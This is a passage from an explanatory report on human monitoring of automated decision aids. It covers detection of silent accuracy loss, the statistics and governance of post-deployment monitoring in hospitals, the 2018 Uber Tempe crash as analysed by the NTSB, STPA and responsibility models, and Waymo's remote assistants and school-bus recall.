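The control-room calculations used a known accuracy for the adviser, but an adviser's accuracy can fall during use without warning. Written procedures are poorly suited to this because most begin with a cue, such as an alarm or an abnormal reading. When an aid's accuracy drops from 90 to 85 percent, its outputs look the same but slightly more of them are wrong, so someone has to infer the drop from the errors.

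### Watching for a drop in accuracy

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with a training phase, usually 60 trials long, in which the aid was right 75 or 90 percent of the time. In the next 100 trials, its accuracy stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Some scenarios tested false alarms, in which the aid reports a scratch that is not there, and others tested misses. Participants checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become less reliable than in training.

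The researchers fitted psychometric functions to these reports. A psychometric function is a curve that gives the probability of a response for each strength of a stimulus. In a hearing test, the stimulus is the loudness of a tone and the response is "I heard it". Here the stimulus is the loss of accuracy in points, L, and the response is having pressed the button by a given trial:

P(report) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βL)).

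The value of α determines how often people report a failure when nothing has changed, and β determines how steeply reports rise as the loss grows. The detection threshold is the loss at which the probability reaches 50 percent, which is −α/β. For an aid that started at 90 percent, α after 100 trials was −2.359 and β was 0.514, so the threshold was 4.6 points. The other thresholds, also in points, were:

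| Trials completed | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The thresholds for 20 trials are well above the largest loss tested, so they show only that few people noticed a loss that early. According to the fitted curves, even a 10-point loss had a 14 percent chance of being reported by trial 20. The difference between the two starting levels of accuracy is statistically clear only from trial 80, when people with the more accurate aid needed a larger loss before they reported one.

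A lower threshold does not mean better detection, because it can also bring more false reports. Setting L to zero in the fitted curves gives the false-report rate. By trial 100, a typical participant had reported a failure that never happened in 31 percent of scenarios with the 75 percent aid and in 9 percent with the 90 percent aid. For a real loss of 5 points, the reporting rates were 68 and 55 percent respectively, and for 10 points they were 91 and 94 percent. People with the 75 percent aid caught more of the small losses partly because they pressed the button more readily. Tan and colleagues suggest that a reliable start leads people to dismiss early errors as chance. They recommend displaying the aid's past performance to lower the threshold, but this would help only if it did not also increase false reports.

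The participants did better than it might appear from these numbers, because their results were close to those of a rule that simply counts errors. For the 90 percent aid, the rule could be to report a failure after 15 or more errors in 100 trials. If errors fall at random, this rule gives a false report 7 percent of the time and detects a 5-point loss of accuracy 54 percent of the time. For the 75 percent aid, a limit of 28 errors gives a false report 28 percent of the time and detects a 5-point loss 70 percent of the time. The main obstacle was therefore that 100 trials contain too little information, and closer attention would not have helped much.

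Participants also varied widely in how readily they reported a loss of accuracy. When the 90 percent aid lost 5 points, the estimated probability of reporting the loss, based on the model, was 16 percent for a participant one standard deviation below average in readiness to report and 89 percent for a participant one standard deviation above. If a system relies on individuals to detect such losses, detection depends heavily on who is on shift.

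### False alarms and misses

The psychometric analysis pools false alarms and misses, so it cannot show which are harder to notice. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) studied how each kind of error changes people's behaviour in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani (2025), one of the researchers, reported in the presentation *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that the aid was either always right or right 70 percent of the time, and that some versions gave more false alarms than misses, or the reverse.

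The researchers measured compliance, which is agreeing with the aid when it gives a warning, and reliance, which is agreeing with it when it gives none. In Yamani's example of a smoke detector, people comply when they leave the building because it sounds, and rely on it when they stay because it is silent. Earlier studies had found that false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance differently, but this may have been because false alarms were easier to notice. Jackson and colleagues therefore made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust then fell by similar amounts, but people still complied less with the aid that gave false alarms and relied less on the aid that missed collisions.

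Asking staff how far they trust an aid would therefore not reveal which kind of error had increased. Records of their actions would be more useful, since a rise in ignored warnings suggests more false alarms. But people can react only to errors they see. Outside the laboratory, staff discover a false alarm when someone investigates it, but they may not discover a miss until it causes harm, so they could go on relying on an aid that had begun to miss things.

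### From short tasks to professional work

Professionals on an ordinary shift would probably notice less than the participants in the inspection experiment, who knew they were looking for a decline in accuracy. Accuracy fell in two-thirds of their scenarios, and they could check every output immediately. At work, a decline may happen once in several years, and people may learn the correct answer weeks later or never. The drone aid's errors were also unusually frequent. Yamani calls error rates of about 30 percent unrealistically high, and rarer errors give a supervisor less to learn from.

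Other evidence is limited and mixed. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), 20 participants were poor at detecting changes in a robot's reliability, but PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. Expertise may well help, but a pilot with several drones can also compare them with one another, while an inspector with one aid can only compare it with their memory of how it used to perform.

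An analyst should therefore not use the laboratory percentages in a risk assessment for professionals. The limit set by the number of cases does apply to professionals, because it would affect even an expert who never lost concentration.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a phone factory knows from long testing that its aid is 90 percent accurate, and wants to find out whether accuracy has dropped to 85 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of declaring a drop that has not happened, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of cases it needs, all with known true answers, is

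n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 252.

The square roots measure how much results vary from case to case, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen risk and power. The drop in accuracy is 0.05. In 250 cases, an aid that is still 90 percent accurate makes about 25 errors, and one that has fallen to 85 percent makes about 37 or 38. The factory would therefore act at about 33 errors.

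An inspector who learns the true answer in 20 cases per shift should expect two errors from the sound aid and three from the worse one. Even with the sound aid, she would see at least three errors on about a third of shifts. If she reported a drop only after seeing at least five errors in a shift, she would keep false reports below 5 percent but catch a real drop on only 17 percent of shifts. Thirteen inspectors who pooled their cases would have 260 in a day.

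Regular monitoring takes more cases per test than a one-off test because false alarms add up. A weekly test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would produce two or three a year. Cutting the risk to 1 percent would reduce that to about one every two years, but each test would need about 400 cases. Measuring misses takes especially many screens because a miss can occur only on a scratched one. If one screen in 100 has a scratch, the factory has to determine the true condition of 25,000 screens to find 250 scratched ones.

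*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for formal tests that need few cases with known answers. It cites a review which found that only 9 percent of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

### A named role with power to withdraw the aid

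No single inspector sees enough cases to notice a drop in accuracy, so the factory needs a named person to collect cases from every shift and find out the correct answers. For software that clears chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the images the software classified as normal. The selection should be random because images that someone already doubted would make the software look less accurate than it is.

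Signals that are easier to collect can supplement these checks. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* describes a hospital that tracks the quality of its slides and the ratio of positive to negative results. A shift in either is a reason to investigate, though it does not prove that accuracy has changed.

The factory should set its threshold before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad month. Guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) call for stating tolerances for false positives and false negatives, and for recalibrating on a schedule and after major changes. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. The factory could investigate at 33 errors in 250 cases and stop using the aid at 40. A sound aid would reach 40 errors in only about one in 500 tests. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026)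 gives an example of a hospital review held weekly or monthly, and also after incidents, sudden shifts in performance and updates.

A threshold is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts and found that monitoring was mostly improvised and that no one was clearly responsible for it. One participant had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. The person who monitors an aid therefore needs time set aside for the job and the authority to withdraw the aid without first persuading the department that bought it.

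Withdrawing the aid also requires a fallback that staff have practised, since unaided skill can fade. The procedure should state who switches the aid off, who takes over its work and what must happen before it is used again. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for a responsible person to approve the aid's return and, where a change warrants it, for the aid to be revalidated.

### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic and what it costs

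*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Technical staff receive automated alerts every day. Each week, the team checks usage, failures and changes in the incoming images, partly with control charts, which plot a measure over time between limits based on earlier data. A steering committee requires a yearly review of every algorithm.

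One algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck so that specialists can build three-dimensional images. In 2024 it increasingly failed to produce any output. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique. The running average of the failure rate also stayed below 5 percent while the monthly rate climbed. When the team pooled the cases for the annual review, it traced the failures to large images and thin slices, often from a new type of scanner. The team stopped sending these scans to the algorithm and developed a new model. In another case, the team learned from weekly counts that a prostate algorithm had stopped receiving images, and withdrew it because an alternative was already in use.

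Both problems left a visible gap where an output should have been. Wrong outputs are harder for the scheme to catch. For three algorithms, the team can compare the output with a specialist's corrected version, but otherwise it depends largely on users to report errors. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a silent failure that monitoring did catch. At UW Health in Wisconsin, the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79 to 35 percent after a template change in software that drafts clinical notes. Staff found the drop, redesigned the template and retrained users. A fall that large would show up in about seven checked notes, so catching it is weak evidence that the same monitoring would find a loss of 5 percentage points.

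Cook and colleagues give no budget or staffing figure for the Mayo scheme, and Wang and Wang found no cost estimate that another hospital could adopt. *Implementation of an adaptable semi-automated nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia (nvHAP) surveillance system* gives a rough guide to the labour. Swiss hospitals spent 55 to 437 hours, 198 on average, setting up and testing an algorithm that screens records for pneumonia. That algorithm monitors infections rather than a learned model, and the hours exclude its later use. Hospitals could share some of the work, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* proposes, which would also bring in cases faster.

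In the Mayo data, the median time to prepare an artery image was 19 minutes with the algorithm's output and 44 minutes without it. The algorithm runs about 159 times a week, so falling back to working without it would take about 66 extra hours of work a week if the difference held for every run and all of it were staff time.

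## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

The operator of a self-driving test car, often called a safety driver, may have only a few seconds to take over from the machine, whereas someone who monitors a diagnostic aid can collect cases for weeks before withdrawing it. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and did not brake until after the impact. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame.

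### What the car detected and when

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. Ryan, Porter and colleagues report in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that the software used several machine-learning components to detect and classify objects and predict their paths. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on but never labelled her a pedestrian.

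| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path, or action | Operator's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | Down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Down |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Down |
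| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking | Down |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the wheel | Road |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object". Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software never kept one label long enough to calculate that she was moving sideways. A stable "pedestrian" label might have helped, although Uber's engineers had not assigned the goal of crossing to pedestrians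 outside a crosswalk.

An unstable label is an ordinary error for a learned component. The rule that discarded the earlier positions was a design choice, and it turned a series of labelling errors into a wrong prediction. The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip, so the failure was silent until the last fifth of a second before impact.

Uber's engineers had also limited the car's braking. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed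 the car gradually. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres.

The delay probably mattered less than the time lost before it. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the emergency began, and stopping from 43 mph at 0.71 g takes about 88 feet. If the software had braked immediately within its limits, the car would have reached Herzberg's position at roughly 35 mph instead of 39, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to the permitted force. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, it would have arrived at about 23 mph. A correct prediction two seconds earlier would have given the car enough room to stop.

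The Volvo also came from the factory with a system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever the driving software was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system active. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either missed it or slowed substantially before hitting it.

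### Two operators, training and the phone rule

With the factory system off and the software's braking limited, Uber depended on the operator. It had all three families of human-error control, but had weakened the separation of responsibilities a few months earlier. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one in the driver's seat who watched the road and one beside them who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording simpler, and it gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the driver, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and removed a person who might have noticed a hazard.

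The second operator had been a limited check on the driver, because their main job was to take notes and because two people who have both watched a car perform well for months can grow complacent together. The NTSB gave no figures comparing cars with one and two operators. Still, a colleague in the next seat makes it harder to use a phone unnoticed, even if that colleague is not watching the road closely.

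Uber trained its operators fairly thoroughly. They spent at least three weeks in a classroom, on a closed course and on the road, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and lack of knowledge about the system as factors. But the training mostly prepared operators to respond to hazards they had seen, while the difficulty was to keep watching the road when the car rarely needed help. Automation complacency grows as a machine becomes more reliable, so each uneventful trip probably made the next one harder to supervise.

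The course also included motorised dummies that stood in for jaywalking pedestrians. Operators said they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software's designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber could have listed this failure in advance, because its trainers were already preparing staff for it. Either the information did not reach the software engineers or they left the hazard to the operator.

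The written procedures required operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and banned phone use. Operators could be dismissed for breaking the phone rule. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber said supervisors checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had used phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

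The recording from that night shows that a check could easily have revealed the problem. The safety driver spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Twenty-three minutes before the crash, on the stretch of road where it later happened, she looked down for 26.5 seconds continuously. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, so a supervisor who watched one minute of that recording would have seen about eight glances. One evening is not enough to establish how she usually worked, but regular checks were needed because 18 other people had already broken the rule.

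### The Board's findings and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against operator complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

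The criminal case ended in July 2023. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that prosecutors had charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. Her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, saying it was a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone and that the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. To determine what she was looking at, NTSB relied on streaming records and the direction of her gaze, since the camera did not show where the phone was. She had told NTSB investigators she was using the tablet, but its data showed no such use.

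### Classifying the operator's act

In Reason's terms, Vasquez's phone use was a violation, because she knew the rule and broke it deliberately. A rule-based mistake may have led to it. After 73 successful runs, she could have come to believe the car would handle this stretch by itself, much as the man at the tank believed that filling always took thirty minutes. The investigation did not establish what she thought, and complacency can develop without conscious judgement.

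The classification affects which remedies could work. More training in spotting pedestrians would not have prevented a violation, but finding out why operators used their phones might have. The dispute over the two phones matters for the same reason. If she was watching a show, managers needed to deal with boredom and poor enforcement. If she was reading work messages, Uber may have been giving operators a reason to break its own rule. The case ended in a plea, so no trial resolved this question.

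But the classification starts with a person's act and covers little about the equipment. Reason's latent conditions can include the single operator, the disabled factory brakes and the discarded positions, yet the scheme has no procedure for finding them. An analyst who stopped after classifying the act would describe the operator correctly but have no reason to examine the software's one-second delay.

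### An STPA of the crash

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and she and John Thomas describe its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Engineers normally use it before an accident, but the analysis below uses hindsight.

The first step is to name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In the Tempe case, the main loss is the death or injury of a road user, and the hazard is that the car moves towards a person without enough distance to stop.

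In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. State and federal authorities set conditions for Uber. Uber's managers set rules for the operators and approve the design of the software. The operator and the software can both control the steering and the brakes. The software gets feedback through its sensors, the operator through the windscreen and tablet, and the managers through the camera recordings. The factory braking system, which Uber had disconnected, would appear as a third controller.

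The third step takes each command and examines four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- Nobody gives it when it is needed. The software does not brake hard for a person in its path because braking would only soften the impact.
- It creates a hazard of its own. The software brakes hard for an object that is not there, and the car behind runs into it.
- It comes at the wrong time. The operator turns the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.
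- It stops too soon or lasts too long. The software releases the brakes because an object's label has changed and its predicted path no longer crosses the car's.

The first and third of these happened at Tempe. Uber had feared unnecessary braking, with some reason. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking. The early release of the brakes is hypothetical, but an analyst who knew that the software discarded an object's history would have had good reason to test for it.

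The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. Much of the explanation is in a controller's process model, its picture of the thing it controls. The software's stored estimate placed Herzberg in the next lane or standing still. The operator may have assumed that the car had detected any obstacle and would brake. When the emergency began, the software delayed its response so that the operator could act, but it gave her no notice of the delay. Uber also expected operators to take over only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misread an object. Even an attentive operator might therefore have spent the time meant for her to act waiting to see whether the car would brake.

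In a second scenario, Uber's managers had a rule, a penalty and a camera, but hardly used the feedback that would have shown whether operators obeyed. In a third, two braking systems could send conflicting commands, and Uber disconnected one instead of deciding which should have priority. An analyst could have found all three scenarios before the crash without knowing that an operator would watch television at the wheel.

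STPA gives no probabilities, so an analyst cannot use it to determine whether the delay prevented more harm from false alarms than it risked in real emergencies. It also treats the classifier largely as a black box that may give wrong feedback, so it does not explain why the label kept changing. An analyst can write "the software mislabels a person pushing a bicycle" only after thinking of that case.

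*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) surveys extensions of STPA for learned components and proposes one called DeepSTPA. DeepSTPA extends the control structure to the process that produces the model, including data collection, training and testing, and it examines the layers inside a neural network. An analyst studying the Tempe crash could treat the choice of training examples as a control action and ask what would happen if the examples included few people walking bicycles across a road at night. Engineers could then look for that specific gap. The NTSB report does not describe the training data, so nobody can tell from it whether the gap existed. DeepSTPA still relies on someone to suggest the missing example, and the inner layers of a large network are hard to interpret.

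### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human tends to take the moral and legal blame, despite having had limited control over how the system behaved. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Vasquez's lawyer argued similarly in court that with no second employee in the car, an accident was only a matter of time.

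The safety driver broke a clear rule in a job whose main duty was to watch the road, and she could take control at any moment by steering or braking. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. If anything, this estimate is low, because it appears to count back from the impact by the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop. A braking car covers less ground in that time than one at a steady speed, so she could have braked later than the estimate assumes and still stopped in time. She therefore had significant control over the outcome, unlike an operator misled by faulty instruments.

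The reply shows that the operator bore some responsibility, but not that she should bear nearly all of it. Her attention was a predictable weak point, and Uber had removed other protections while relying on it. The NTSB accounted for this by listing the company's failures alongside hers. The criminal courts convicted only the operator, so Elish's argument fits the prosecution better than the investigation.

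A group at the University of York offers a way to separate the questions that "who was responsible?" runs together. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, use four senses of the word, which they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as the operator's duty to watch the road.
- Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome.
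- Legal responsibility means liability to punishment, compensation or a court order.
- Moral responsibility, in this first version of the model, concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame.

In the later paper, Ryan and colleagues replaced the last definition with answerability. A person is answerable if others may fairly ask them to justify what they did, and a good justification can free them of blame. Software can be a cause, but in their model it cannot be answerable. The researchers made the change because they found the usual concepts too condemning and restrictive, and thought it might be unfair to blame developers who had taken due care to reduce risk.

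The researchers apply the model to Tempe in two diagrams. The first shows the tasks of each person, organisation and machine before the accident, and the second marks each task that went wrong with a word such as "late" or "insufficient". In their analysis, the operator is answerable for insufficient monitoring and a late intervention, and is criminally liable for endangerment. The driving software is a cause of the accident but is not answerable for it. Uber is answerable for insufficient risk assessment, which led to poor software requirements, a late warning and a heavier burden on the operator. Herzberg's crossing also contributed causally, and the researchers add that she would have been answerable for it had she survived. They conclude that failures elsewhere had made the operator more likely to become a "liability sink", a term for a person who absorbs blame for a machine's output.

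The diagrams draw on published accounts of the accident, so they organise known facts rather than uncover new ones, and they do not show how much each factor contributed. Their most useful result is to show that the investigation named no individual who had made the risk assessment, so Uber appears as a single institution. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Ryan and colleagues also see a possible responsibility gap around the software, since the behaviour of learned components is hard to predict. That explanation fits the changing labels better than it fits the one-second delay, the discarded positions or the disconnected brakes, because people decided on those three and could have explained them if asked. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, which the York group considers a missed opportunity to test who was liable in civil law.

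### Changes to the cars and the testing rules

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, with the driver responsible only for watching the road and taking over control. A new camera system sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Drivers now spend at most four hours per shift at the wheel, with a break after two, and each signs the phone policy. Uber also created a safety department separate from the development teams, and any employee can ask it to suspend testing over a safety concern.

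The changes to the car depend less on anyone's attention. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking could stay on, and set rules for which system has priority. Uber's software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, allows for jaywalking, and brakes without the one-second delay even when braking can only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This result is encouraging, but engineers who know the case can fix it without fixing similar ones. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, though it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, where sudden braking is less dangerous than at 45 mph.

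Rules for safety drivers varied by state when NTSB reported in November 2019. California required a permit, special training for operators and active monitoring of the car. Pennsylvania's guidance, which the crash had influenced, called for a plan to prevent fatigue and inattention. For testing above 25 mph, it also called for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single operator. Applying to test in Pennsylvania was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied, and all used two operators. Arizona still had no special requirements for a test car with a person inside, so another company could have tested there as Uber had. NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing operator inattention, and that a group of experts review the application before testing began.

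## Remote assistants for driverless cars

Companies that remove the safety driver from their cars still employ people to help the cars remotely, from offices that may be thousands of miles away. When the driving software can't resolve a scene, it sends camera images and a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers, approves a plan that the software has proposed, or suggests a path, perhaps around a badly parked truck. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how they use these assistants. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. The reply from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs more than 3,000 robotaxis in six US cities, describes a pool of assistants who don't watch any car continuously. Each answers one car's request, usually within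 seconds, and then takes the next request from another car.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. Most of the companies rule this out. Tesla lets its assistants take over as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

A slow connection matters more when a remote worker drives the car than when they answer its questions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It criticises Waymo for an average one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for overseas assistants, compared with 150 for those in the United States. At 35 mph a car travels about 5 feet in the extra 100 milliseconds, which matters to someone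 who is steering, but the added delay hardly matters when an assistant takes several seconds to answer a question about a stationary scene.

A bigger difficulty for assistants is that the software sends them mainly the cases that are hard for it. Someone driving through a city sees many ordinary buses for every puzzling one, and has usually watched the street for a while before reaching it. An assistant joins partway through, sees what the cameras show and leaves. An assistant's experience may also go out of date, because the cases change as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. The answers it uses therefore concern the scenes that stayed unclear longest,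 and assistants who know that most of their answers go unused may take less care over them.

### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began investigating Waymo after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car with no human supervisor on board stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off.

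Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. The fix gave waiting for the bus priority over clearing the road. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

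As at Tempe, a rule that people had chosen made a prediction error dangerous. Waymo does not state whether the new prediction method was learned. Either way, engineers changed one part of the system, and an older, unchanged part began to behave incorrectly. The company's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and the complete fix came eight weeks later.

The Austin school district asked Waymo for a stronger control, keeping its cars off the road while school buses were running, which would have been elimination in the hierarchy of controls. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had complied, and noted that the district had documented 19 violations. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, which also reports at least four violations between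 the update and late January. Waymo has pointed out that this is a slower rate than before, though the period included the winter holidays.

The violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The Austin counts up to January do not show that pattern, so NHTSA is presumably counting later incidents or incidents in other cities. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

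### A wrong answer in Austin

Waymo's recall report does not mention remote assistants, and the fault it describes can occur without human error. But federal investigators have documented an assistant giving one wrong answer after the fix. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives the order of events on 12 January 2026.

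Shortly before 8 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus was picking up children on a wide Austin street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. One more vehicle followed it, and nobody was hurt.

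The NTSB has not yet reported what the assistant saw, how long the reply took or why it was wrong. The assistant may have pressed the wrong button, which would be a slip, or misread the scene, which would be a mistake. Still, several known features of the task made an error more likely.

The wording combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. An assistant who could not make out the signals might also have chosen "No", especially if the screen offered no way to answer "I can't tell". Although the assistant was asked only for a fact, the answer served as permission to drive.

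The remote assistant may have had a poor view of the bus. Two lanes separated the car's lane from the bus's, and traffic was passing in one of them. A strobing light is dark part of the time, so it can look switched off in a still image or a jerky video. By the time the assistant replied, four vehicles had driven past the bus, and anyone watching could have concluded from this that its signals were off.

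Waymo says only that requests take seconds on average. Motional judges its assistants partly by how quickly they resolve a request, which rewards fast guesses. The assistant in Austin had no need to hurry, because the car was already stationary. The wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have made the car wait briefly.

Because the costs are so unequal, a car should not discard its own doubts when it receives a "No". Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70 percent. Suppose also that assistants answer "No" for 2 percent of buses with active signals and 98 percent of the rest. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

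(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.045,

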